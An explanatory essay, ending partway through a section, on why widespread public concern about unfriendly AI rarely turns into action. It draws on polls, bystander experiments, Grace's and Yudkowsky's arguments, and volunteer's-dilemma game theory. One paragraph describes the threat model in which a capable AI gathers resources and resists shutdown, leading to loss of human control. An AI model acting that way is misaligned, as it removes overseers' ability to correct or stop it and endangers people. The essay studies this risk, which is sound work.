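# Public awareness of the danger of unfriendly AI, and why it rarely becomes personal action

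## Unfriendly AI and the steps from awareness to action

In September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Far fewer people joined protests that autumn. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside the San Francisco office of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported about a thousand at a march in London.

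The awareness-action gap is the difference between the share of people who recognise a problem and the share who contribute to solving it. Awareness means knowing that somebody claims the risk exists. Concern means telling a pollster that the risk is worrying. Contribution means doing something about it, such as signing a petition, marching, voting on the issue, giving money or working on it. Protest turnout understates contribution, since people can do several of these things from home, but the undercount is far too small to close the gap.

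### What "unfriendly AI" meant

The term "unfriendly AI" goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the design features that a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need. He capitalized the word to mark it as a technical term for a property that engineers would have to build in. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humans and humanity, and called the evil machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* "unFriendly".

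Hostile AI of the kind seen in films soon became the less important case. Yudkowsky had already listed "uncaring" beside "hostile" among the ways an AI might turn out, and by the end of the decade people in his circle used "unfriendly AI", or UFAI, for any very capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare, whether or not anyone intended harm. Few people use the term now. Researchers use "misaligned AI", and call the work of preventing it "alignment". Policy documents tend to use "loss of control", and Quinnipiac's release uses "rogue AI agents". Existential risk is a wider category that covers any risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, whatever the source.

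Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably predict what aims a trained system will pursue in unfamiliar situations. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system might gather resources and resist being shut down. If such a system outmatched people at planning and technical work, and its aims left out something people need, humanity could lose control of events and might not survive, even if neither the system nor its makers were malicious. Critics dispute how likely each step is and how soon any of it could happen.

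### How early writers explained the inaction

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) addresses a question its author is sometimes asked, which is why more people aren't doing something about an existential risk if it is real. He suggests that errors of judgement measured by psychologists could be part of the answer. People on flood plains tend to prepare for floods as large as the recent ones, and nobody remembers an extinction. The amount people will pay to prevent harm can also rise much more slowly than the harm itself. In one study, people would pay $78 to save 20,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. In another, a 600-fold increase in the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water raised the amount people would pay only about fourfold. Yudkowsky also mentions films in which the world ends up safe, the moral satisfaction that people can get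 more easily by giving to other charities, and the unpleasantness of the subject, which may lead people to look for arguments that humanity will survive.

Most of these answers explain why somebody would underrate the danger, but they do less to explain why a person who already rates it highly still does nothing. Yudkowsky's last answer, bystander apathy, covers that case. The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to help when others who could also help are present. Psychologists usually attribute it to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could, and pluralistic ignorance, in which each person wrongly infers from the others' calm that they are not worried. Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is responding to a risk may themselves be waiting to see how others react before they respond.

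At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns that anyone who accuses an opponent of a psychological error should first refute the opponent's factual errors. The same applies to explanations of inaction on AI risk. Attributing inaction to bias assumes that the inactive person is wrong about the risk, and experiments on bystanders can't establish whether AI is dangerous.

LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky helped start in 2009, soon had threads about reaching the public. One from that year, *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, took its name from the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The poster had talked to many clever people about the problem, and almost all of them either had some reason to do nothing or went back to talking about a new car. The poster suspected that this was due to conformity, and thought that acquaintances unplugged their phone chargers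 for the sake of the climate because it had become the accepted thing to do, which wasn't true of acting on AI risk.

A commenter rejected the premise, arguing that decades of films and novels had made the idea familiar and "everybody is already aware" that AI might kill us, in the way that they are aware of meteors and alien invasions. On this view, the public lacked a credible case that the danger was probable and near, and more publicity would only add to a vague awareness that led nobody to act. A donor to the Singularity Institute complained in the same exchange that its supporters went from "this might happen" to "this is likely" without showing how they got there. Another contributor replied that, given the stakes, even a modest probability was enough. Someone objected that holding AI back could also end in extinction, if humanity then lacked the means to deal with some other threat.

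The commenter's diagnosis looks only half right today. If 73% of a country now calls the risk concerning, either people lacked more than a persuasive case, or many of the 73% don't mean much by their answer. Another participant in the thread raised a problem that persuasion would not solve, which was that they could not see what an average person would do about AI apart from donating to the Singularity Institute. They thought mass acceptance of the cause might produce the equivalent of unplugged chargers, or something worse.

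Environmental researchers had already spent years studying why concern often fails to lead to action, a problem they called the "value-action gap". Anja Kollmuss and Julian Agyeman reviewed this research in *Mind the Gap* (2002). Models from the early 1970s had assumed that knowledge leads to concern and concern to action, but studies found that people who knew and cared a good deal about the environment often did little for it. Kollmuss and Agyeman concluded that no single model could capture all the influences on behavior, which included money, institutions, social norms and old habits as well as knowledge and values. The question about AI is essentially the same, with the added difficulty that people worried about AI have no household equivalent of driving less or recycling.

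### Two models of the path to action

Bibb Latané and John Darley, who ran the first bystander experiments in the 1960s, divided the path to helping into steps. In *The Unresponsive Bystander* (1970) they argued that a person who helps in an emergency must get through five of them:

1. notice the event;
2. interpret it as an emergency;
3. take responsibility for helping;
4. know how to help;
5. act.

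A person must get through all five steps to help, so the losses multiply. If half of those who reach each step get through it, about 3% of people end up helping (0.5⁵). If four in five get through, about a third do (0.8⁵). Several modest obstacles can therefore produce a wide gap between awareness and action, even if no single obstacle is large.

Shalom Schwartz set out his norm activation model at length in 1977. In this model, a person who becomes aware that something has bad consequences for others, and accepts some responsibility for them, comes to feel a moral obligation to act, which Schwartz called a personal norm. Someone who feels this obligation and then considers the burden of acting may revise the earlier judgements, deciding that the problem is less serious or that it is someone else's responsibility. Latané and Darley's sequence has no such backward step, but it includes noticing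 and knowing how to help as separate steps, which the short form of Schwartz's model leaves out.

Ruth, an imagined bookkeeper in Ohio, first has to come across a news item about AI and human extinction, then take it as a claim about the world. If she treats it as fiction, like *Terminator*, she has completed only the first step. Next she has to judge whether the danger is an emergency. Experts disagree, and her colleagues use chatbots all day without alarm. She may take their calm as a sign that they know better, while they take hers the same way. Or she may accept the danger but think it is far off, like the LessWrong commenter who agreed that unfriendly AI could be a disaster for the human race but compared worrying about it at the time to worrying about global warming in 1862.

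Someone who believes that the danger is real and fairly near may still see it as a job for Congress, the companies or people who understand computers. If she feels partly responsible, she needs something to do. She could write to her representative, sign a petition or join a rally, if she hears of one and thinks it would help. Then she has to follow through. The rally outside OpenAI in October 2026 was part of a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses, held on a Tuesday. Somebody with a job, or with friends who would find a placard embarrassing, may well intend to go but end up at work instead.

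Ruth could tell a pollster that she was "somewhat concerned" after the first, second or fourth step, so a poll of concern cannot show which step people stop at.

The LessWrong thread contains two real cases, both from the same commenter. A roommate agreed that AI risk was a big deal but never connected it with the time he gave to cancer fundraisers, and the commenter doubted that he would do anything differently. A friend was much more upset, and asked how anyone could go on living as normal instead of working to fix the problem. He then reasoned that he had only a small chance of making a difference, and said he would prefer to "stick my head in the sand" and forget about it. In Schwartz's terms, the friend felt the duty and retreated from it, whereas the roommate seems never to have felt it. The commenter allowed that the friend's choice might be rational for someone who cared only about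 a small group of people. The proposed remedy was social pressure, on the reasoning that many more people would give at least something if they were criticized as much for not donating to the cause as for not recycling.

### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

There are six competing explanations for the gap between awareness and action. Each places the obstacle at a different point and implies different survey and experimental results.

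| Explanation | Ruth's position | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | She doubts that the danger is real or near, whatever she tells a pollster | Concern shrinks when a survey asks for a probability and a date; the few who firmly believe act much more than the rest |
| Low salience | She believes it, but other issues matter more to her | People call the risk likely and leave it off their list of top issues; action rises when AI dominates the news |
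| Responsibility left to others | She thinks that somebody else should or will deal with it | People name another party as responsible; a request addressed to one person works better than a general appeal |
| Low efficacy | She thinks that nothing she could do would change the outcome | Proof that earlier campaigns worked raises action and leaves concern unchanged |
| Cost | She would act if it took less time, money or embarrassment | Many sign, fewer donate and very few march |
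| No route in | She is willing and cannot find anything useful to do | Willing people take up a specific offer when they get one; applicants far outnumber places |

Some evidence fits more than one row. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% placed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents expected extinction and did not rank AI as an important issue. Low salience is the most obvious explanation, but the answers may be closer to disbelief, since a person can pick "likely" from a list without holding a belief that guides anything else she does. Asking the same voters when they expect extinction would help to separate the two, because someone who expects it in the year 2300 has good reason to rank it below the price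 of food.

Responsibility and efficacy are just as easy to confuse. When Ruth says that it makes no difference whether she acts, she may mean that plenty of other people will act anyway, or that nothing anybody does will work. An experimenter could tell these apart by varying what she hears about how many others are acting. If she learns that few are, she should do more if she had been leaving the job to them, but less, or at least no more, if she thought the cause hopeless.

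Trust in institutions may interfere even earlier. *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk*, another LessWrong post, describes research in which the larger and more complex a problem looked, the more people tried to avoid learning about it and the more they trusted existing institutions, such as the government, to handle it. The post suggests that this might explain why people are so unwilling to look at existential risk, and recommends starting them on a simpler danger, such as large asteroids. If the finding carries over to AI, a campaign that stresses the size of the threat could make some people stop paying attention and leave the matter to the authorities.

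Schwartz's backward step also makes surveys harder to interpret. Inactive people who say they doubt the risk may be inactive because they doubt it, or they may have talked themselves into doubt because acting would have demanded too much of them. Researchers cannot tell from a single survey which came first, but they could find out with an experiment or by interviewing the same people repeatedly.

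Inaction can also be reasonable. A person may have examined the arguments and found them weak, have a sick parent to look after, or have concluded that every available action would be useless or harmful. A society does not need most of its members to work on each danger it faces. People who want safe bridges pay taxes and leave the inspections to engineers. This division of labour fails when there are too few specialists, or when they cannot act without public pressure and nobody applies it.

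## The bystander experiments and whether they apply to AI risk

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death outside her apartment building in New York, and *The New York Times* later reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping. Preachers and commentators blamed moral decay or the coldness of city life. John Darley and Bibb Latané suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the cause. Each neighbour could see lights in other windows, so each could assume that someone else would call the police. They tested the idea in two experiments, which writers on AI have used to explain why so few people respond to a danger that many have heard of.

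### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 students at New York University, 59 of them women, for what they described as a discussion of personal problems in college life. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. The experimenter said that the separate rooms would spare everyone embarrassment, and that he would not be listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the other voices each student heard came from a tape.

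The first voice the student heard was that of a young man, who reluctantly mentioned that he was prone to seizures when he studied hard. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked, said he was going to die and fell silent. The experimenter timed how long the student took to leave the room and report it, and ended the trial after six minutes. The experimenter varied the number of other people the student believed were listening.

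| Other listeners, apart from the victim | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought they were alone with the victim eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others could also hear it.

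Because the students could not see or hear one another, none of them could have been reassured by the others' calm. Almost all of them believed the seizure was real, and the experimenters excluded the two who did not. Only the knowledge that others were present could explain the difference. Darley and Latané gave three reasons why this might matter: each person feels less of the duty to help because everyone shares it, any blame is shared in the same way, and someone may already have gone for help, so a second helper would be useless or in the way. Psychologists tend to call all three "diffusion of responsibility", but the third is a belief about what others have done, and it is often correct.

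The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still deciding whether to help when the trial ended. Students' scores on scales of alienation, Machiavellianism and social responsibility did not predict how quickly they helped. Students in the larger groups said they knew others were listening, but that this had not affected what they did.

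### The smoke-filled room

In Latané and Darley's other experiment, reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the bystanders could see each other. Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began coming through a vent in the wall. Of those who were alone, 75% left to report it. Others sat with two actors who, according to the Macmillan textbook, looked up briefly at the smoke and went back to their forms. Only 10% of these students reported it. When all three people in the room were real subjects, someone reported the smoke in 38% of the groups.

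That 38% is three groups out of eight, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 75%. Even the top of this range is far below the 98% (1 − 0.25³) expected if the three people in each group had acted independently, each as likely to report the smoke as a student alone.

The students who did nothing mostly said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) quotes the original description, in which many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suspected a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Being in a group also slowed noticing. A lone student typically saw the smoke within five seconds, while the first person in a group took about 20.

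This looks like pluralistic ignorance, with each student trying to seem calm while checking the others' faces. The smoke experiment shows it more clearly than the seizure experiment does, because the students could see one another's reactions and a fire would have endangered them too. It does not rule out diffusion of responsibility, since a student in a group of three could have left the reporting to someone else.

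Several readers commenting on *Bystander Apathy* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a LessWrong post about these experiments, pointed out a weakness in the version with actors. Two people who ignore smoke may seem to know it is harmless, and it could be sensible to believe them. One reader added that if real subjects each reported the smoke 10% of the time, 27% of trios would report it, so the observed 38% suggested that the actors discouraged reporting more than ordinary strangers did. Eight groups are too few to support that argument, since 27% of eight is about two groups and the experimenters observed three. The objection about what the actors seemed to know still holds, and it matters for AI because some of the calm people are experts.

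### Less help from each person, or less help in total

A victim does not care how likely any one bystander is to help, only whether somebody does. Darley and Latané kept the two apart. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, and they decide independently, the victim gets help with probability

1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

With the rates from the table, the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure comes to 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra listeners almost exactly made up for each one being less likely to help, but help came later. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, the victim had about a 50% chance of having been helped if there was one listener, and no chance if there were five.

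In the smoke-filled room experiment, only 38% of groups reported the smoke, compared with 75% of people who were alone. This is probably because people in the shared room saw one another stay still and did the same, whereas walls in the seizure experiment kept the students' decisions separate. Diffusion of responsibility alone would therefore leave a fair number of people in a large population who act, though each perhaps later than they should. Pluralistic ignorance is more dangerous because each person's inaction encourages the others', and a whole room can end up doing nothing.

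### How well the effect has held up

The *New York Times* story about the attack on Genovese, which prompted the research, was badly wrong. In a 2016 correction, quoted by a reader of an LSE blog post on climate inaction, the newspaper said it had "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived". No witness saw the whole attack, and many thought they were hearing lovers or drunks quarrelling. Two people called the police, and a 70-year-old woman went out and held Genovese until they came. Some neighbours ignored cries for help, but others seem to have misread what they heard, which has more to do with ambiguity than with a shared refusal to act.

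The evidence from the experiments does not depend on the story. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of people would help when alone, a drop of that size would leave about 36% helping with others present. The most famous result, the fall from 85% to 31% in the seizure experiment, is a drop of about 1.5 standard deviations, several times larger than the typical one.

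Fischer and colleagues' findings help to explain this. The bystander effect was weaker when the other bystanders were real people who were not in on the experiment than when they were passive actors or only "virtually present", and the founding experiments relied on actors and recorded voices. The effect was also weaker among people who knew each other. A reader of *Bystander Apathy* cited another of Latané and Darley's experiments, in which 70% of pairs of friends helped, compared with 40% of pairs of strangers.

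Danger also influences the bystander effect. In an experiment by Fischer and others, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of people sitting alone went to help, but only 6% of those with company did. When he was large and brutal, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company went to help. Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and that the resulting alarm pushes them to act. If so, the bystander effect depends heavily on doubt about whether anything is wrong.

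*Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined real fights instead, using street-camera footage from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander stepped in to help in nine conflicts out of ten, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The footage included fights that bystanders settled before the police heard of them, which police files leave out. According to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*, the study was limited because the cameras were in areas full of bars and nightclubs, where some of the helpers may have been drinking, and because the researchers could only observe correlations.

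The street study by Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped, while most laboratory studies measure whether a given person did. Both findings can be true, as the arithmetic above shows, so the street study does not refute the bystander effect, although readers sometimes take it that way. A street fight is also visible, noisy and easy to recognize.

Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, described an experiment in which people worked on a task beside a virtual agent that could also act. They reported feeling less responsible for the outcome, although their brain activity showed that they tracked their own actions more closely. The experiment supports diffusion of responsibility as a feeling, but because nobody in it needed help, it provides little evidence about whether people act on that feeling.

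### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

*Bystander Apathy* starts with the claim that people in larger groups are less likely to act, both individually and collectively. This holds in the smoke experiment, but only for the first minute or so of the seizure experiment. Yudkowsky then argues against the cynical view that bystanders only want to escape blame. The smoke could have harmed the students themselves, and telling people about the bystander effect seems to reduce it, even though it makes them no more likely to be blamed. He wonders what would happen in a crowd where everyone had been told.

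The post's practical advice comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who says that a person who needs help should point at one person and ask them directly. A reader added Cialdini's account of his own car accident. Drivers were passing without stopping, so he pointed at them individually, telling one to call the police and the others to pull over. They did so at once, and drivers coming the other way then stopped too. The post itself does not discuss AI. One reader related it to global warming. Another asked why, in that case, people argue so much about abortion and drugs, and suggested that different habits may govern talking about a problem and writing to one's representative about it.

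In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky applied the smoke-filled room experiment to AI. He was addressing people who thought it too early to work on the dangers of AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a human mind. He argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and walk out when they hear an alarm. He concluded that they hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they are worried about wasting their time. An alarm removes this fear by creating common knowledge. Everybody knows that it has gone off and that everybody else knows it too, so nobody loses face by leaving.

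Yudkowsky argued that no advance in AI could do the same, because people can always dispute what an advance means. When a computer does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people can conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. Many did so when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Yudkowsky largely agreed with them. He took the victories of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general, but accepted that anyone could argue otherwise.

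Yudkowsky did not think waiting for the experts to become alarmed would work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. He inferred that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

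Yudkowsky also collected leading researchers' descriptions of what would convince them that AGI was close. They said they would have to see how to build it with existing tools, find that their work no longer felt difficult, or be struck by how intelligent a machine seemed in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these conditions would be met only when AGI was about to arrive or already had, so anyone waiting for an agreed signal would wait too long.

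His prediction about milestones has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signals. AI systems have since achieved them all without general agreement that AGI was near. His account of why alarms work is less secure. One reader replied that people respond to fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood. If that is right, preparation matters at least as much as common knowledge, and a society could rehearse its response to an AI incident before anybody agreed that one had happened.

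### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that people are slower to show caution when others are watching, but she argues that concern still rises in steps as evidence accumulates, people talk, and a few of them accept the embarrassment of speaking early. In her view, social pressure makes each step slower than it should be, but it doesn't keep people frozen until an alarm sounds.

Her first argument is that alarms don't reliably get people out of buildings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm rang as well, and the person sitting among actors still stayed put. Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, told her that the experiment was real, though his team never wrote it up. He also said that people were always slower when they had company. In another film, people heard a fire alarm and waited for instructions, then moved quickly when a person in a vest told them to leave. Ten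 people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

She thinks fire alarms help in several ways, and that creating common knowledge is at most one of them. Alarms wake people, they are painfully loud, and schools and employers punish those who ignore them. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides their own nerves, which makes it easier to get up and look around. This last kind of help comes in degrees and doesn't require universal agreement. She suggested two things that could serve this purpose for AI: the language model GPT-3, which was then new, and her own survey, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

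Grace also argues from two historical cases. She could find no moment in either that made caution respectable to everyone at once. Scientists became worried about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, after a few of them objected to certain experiments. Their concern spread despite opposition from colleagues and led to the Asilomar conference on the safety of the research. In the other case, governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a scientific report, which was written because a few people were already worried enough to investigate.

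Grace describes how concern can build in a small group. One person casually asks whether anybody else can smell something. Another says yes, sounding slightly more concerned, and somebody gets up to look. The same process can also lower a group's concern. Grace was once in a city square with colleagues when they heard an extremely loud bang. They remarked on it, made jokes about bombs and changed the subject. She stayed worried and secretly looked it up on her phone.

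Grace is less sure that fear of looking frightened is the cause. Students in the seizure experiment could not see one another, yet the presence of others still held them back. She also finds that many things are hard to do in front of people even when doing them wouldn't reveal fear, such as wearing a cape or leaving a room to collect banknotes falling past the window. One of her guesses is that walking out of a room amounts to asking everyone to follow, which is humiliating if they don't. She uses a friend's word, "groupstruck", for anyone hampered in this way by being observed.

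Her most radical doubt is whether groups get it wrong at all. Three people who find some smoke only mildly suspicious have more to go on than one such person, so the lone student may be the one who overreacts. There was no fire, but this is weak support for her argument, because the experimenters had made sure that the smoke was harmless and the students had no good way of knowing it. Her doubt does expose a limit of the method, since no ethical experimenter can expose students to a real fire, and so nobody has measured how often a calm group is right.

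Events since 2021 fit Grace's account of concern better than Yudkowsky's. No single event made it acceptable to worry about AI, yet most American adults in Quinnipiac's poll now say that they do. Events fit her account of action less well, because she described escalating talk that ends with people leaving the room. But she wrote in a footnote that she was more worried about AI than average, and suspected that the moment when everyone agreed to act would come too late.

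### Where AI risk differs from the laboratory

In *On bystander effects regarding AI risk*, Schubert (2022) noted that people cite the bystander effect as a reason why society does not invest more in reducing AI risk, and asked how worried we should be about the effect. That depends on how closely AI risk resembles the situations in the bystander experiments, and it differs from them in at least six ways.

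The most obvious difference is that the seizure lasted a couple of minutes, while people have had decades to discuss AI. They can read about it, change their minds, and raise it with one friend before raising it with a group, which should weaken pluralistic ignorance. More time doesn't guarantee this, though. The three students in the smoke-filled room were free to talk to each other throughout, and in the seizure experiment nobody who had failed to report within three minutes did so in the three that remained. People can settle into inaction quickly, and they may get used to a danger that has been in the news for years.

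Someone reading about AI at home doesn't share a scene with other bystanders, and so is more like the students with headphones, who knew that others could hear but couldn't tell what they were doing. That favours diffusion of responsibility over pluralistic ignorance. The reader at home is under less pressure to appear calm, but also doesn't see anyone get up to help. The belief that somebody else must already be dealing with the problem was false in the laboratory but is partly true of AI, because some people work on it full time, though an outsider can't easily judge whether there are enough of them.

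A bystander to AI risk is also a potential victim, unlike a bystander to the seizure or to most of the emergencies that psychologists have studied. The smoke experiment suggests that self-interest may not overcome people's reluctance to act, because the students stayed seated in what could have been a burning building. Personal danger seems to counter the bystander effect only when people are convinced the danger is real, as they were with the large, violent man. Being a potential victim should therefore weaken the effect for people who already believe that AI may kill them, but it changes little for everyone else.

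Darley and Latané distinguished direct intervention, such as swimming out to someone who is drowning, from reporting an emergency to someone who can deal with it. Reporting takes no expertise. They thought this might explain why students were no slower to report the emergency when they believed that one of the other listeners was a premedical student with experience in an emergency ward. Only five students were in that condition, so the evidence is weak. Technical research on AI safety is direct intervention, and most people are right to leave it to those who are good at it. Writing to a member of Congress is closer to reporting, so not being an expert is a much weaker reason for not writing than for not doing the research.

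Experts disagree about the danger of AI, and neither experiment included such a disagreement. To a layperson, a prominent researcher who dismisses the danger looks rather like the actors who went back to their questionnaires, except that the researcher may really know something. Deferring to such a person is reasonable, but it keeps the danger ambiguous, and bystander effects are strongest when danger is ambiguous. Other experts are loudly warning of the danger, whereas nobody raised an alarm in the smoke-filled room. Grace points out that when one person voices concern, it becomes easier for the next to do so, and that worried people can eventually form a camp whose members earn approval for their worry. From then on, a person's reaction may depend more on which camp they belong to than on how many people are watching. Other people's calm may also result from persuasion that an interested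 party has paid for. The LSE post listed fear of looking stupid among the causes of inaction on climate change, and a commenter answered that the real cause was the money the fossil fuel industry had spent on persuading people that there was no problem.

The last difference is how much help is needed. One report was enough to save the man with the seizure, so four listeners could stay silent without harm as long as the fifth got up in time. When one person is enough, greater numbers can make up for individual reluctance, because a large enough population will nearly always contain somebody who acts. If a million people each have a one in 100,000 chance of taking up a cause, about ten of them will. But reducing the danger from AI probably takes sustained effort from many people, so how much each person does matters. If the presence of others halves the average person's effort, it halves the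 total too.

The experiments show that concerned people can fail to act and may not know why. This is a more limited claim than the one people usually draw from the comparison. Participants had at most four other listeners, far too few to support the LSE post's suggestion that people divide their responsibility for the climate by the world's population. Nobody has run an experiment with millions of bystanders.

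### Misjudging what other people think

Pluralistic ignorance is easier to test than most explanations of inaction because it requires people to be wrong about what others think. Researchers can ask people what they think and what they suppose others think, then compare the answers.

In a 2024 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Peter Andre and colleagues asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes. On average, respondents guessed that 43% of people in their own country would.

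A gap of 26 percentage points is a large misreading, and it is consistent with pluralistic ignorance. But the 69% only said they would pay, and nobody in the survey had to. Respondents who guessed 43% may have been estimating how many of their neighbours would actually pay, and that guess could be closer to the truth than the neighbours' own answers.

The same pair of questions would work for AI. Pollsters could ask Americans whether AI could threaten human survival, then ask those who say yes how many out of 100 Americans would agree. In Quinnipiac's poll, the true figure was 73. An average guess of 40 would suggest that many people keep quiet because they think their view is unusual. An average guess of 70 would mean that they already know most people agree with them, and that something else is stopping them.

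## The volunteer's dilemma and the case for leaving it to others

People may leave a problem to others without making a mistake, even when they know exactly how worried everyone else is. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed this with a simple game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Everyone in a group of *N* people receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts bears a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They all choose at the same time, without talking to each other. Ten neighbours in a power cut are in roughly this position if each is willing to wait on hold to the electricity company but would much prefer that someone else did.

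The best choice in this game depends on what the others do. A person should call if they know that nobody else will, but not if they know that somebody will.

### How often nobody acts

The group does best if exactly one person acts, but people who cannot talk to each other have no way to choose that person. Game theorists therefore look for a symmetric equilibrium, a probability of acting that nobody has a reason to change if everyone else uses it too.

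Let *q* be the probability that each person stays out. Someone who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays out gets *b* unless the other *N* − 1 people all stay out as well, which happens with probability q^(N−1). A person will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

This rearranges to

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

and the probability that all *N* people stay out is

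q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| Group size | Each person stays out | Nobody acts | Expected number of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.26 |
| 100 | 98% | 9.8% | 2.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9998% | 10% | 2.30 |

Larger groups fail more often because each member is less likely to act. For each person to be indifferent between acting and staying out, the chance that all the others stay out must equal c/b, here 10%, whatever the size of the group. The group fails only if the remaining person stays out too. In a pair, that person acts 90% of the time, which prevents most of the failures. In a group of 100, that person hardly ever acts, so the failure rate is close to 10%.

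As the group grows, the expected number of volunteers levels off near ln(*b*/*c*), or 2.3, so a large country would produce about as many volunteers as a village. A larger group doesn't make anyone better off either, since each person's average payoff is *b* − *c* whatever the group's size.

This result also holds for altruists. Suppose each person cares so much about the others that *b* is a billion times *c*. The expected number of volunteers rises only to about 21, and the chance that nobody acts falls to one in a billion. Almost everyone in a large population of altruists would decline to volunteer, and they would be right to, provided that one volunteer was enough.

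### When one volunteer is not enough

Changing a government's policy on AI takes many people. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) analyses a game in which at least *k* people must contribute for a joint effort to succeed, and contributors lose what they put in if it fails. A contribution then makes a difference only if exactly *k* − 1 others contribute. It is wasted if fewer do and unnecessary if more do.

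Inaction is much more stable when the job needs two or more people. In Diekmann's game, where one volunteer is enough, a person who expected everybody else to stay out would step in. When more are needed, she can achieve nothing alone, so "nobody contributes" is always an equilibrium, however valuable the goal. There may be better equilibria, but even in the best symmetric one the chance of success falls as the group grows. If six contributors are needed and the cost of contributing is a fifth of the benefit, groups of up to 22 have some chance of succeeding, but in larger groups the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

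The reason is that each person becomes less likely to tip the balance as the number of contributors needed rises. By Nöldeke and Peña's formula, if the cost is a tenth of the benefit, a very large group can still succeed when it needs 16 contributors but not when it needs 17. If it needs 300, the cost to each person must be below about 2.3% of the value that person places on success. If it needs 100,000, the limit is about 0.13%. Altruism matters far more here than in the one-volunteer game, because someone who cares about other people's survival values success much more.

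Refunding contributors whenever too few come forward also helps, because there is then always an equilibrium in which people contribute with some probability. A promise to march only if 100,000 others promise the same works similarly, since nobody has to march in a small crowd.

Real groups also differ from the model in ways that could help them. The model's players are identical, choose at the same time and never meet again, whereas campaigners can talk to each other, recruit friends and see who turned up last time.

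### What players do when money is at stake

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play Diekmann's game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteer, but this happened less often. Goeree and colleagues could explain this result by assuming some randomness in people's choices, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one person who volunteers against her own strict interest.

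In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much larger groups. The 648 participants, in laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia, each made a single decision. If at least one person volunteered, everyone in the group earned €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The predictions in the table come from the formula above.

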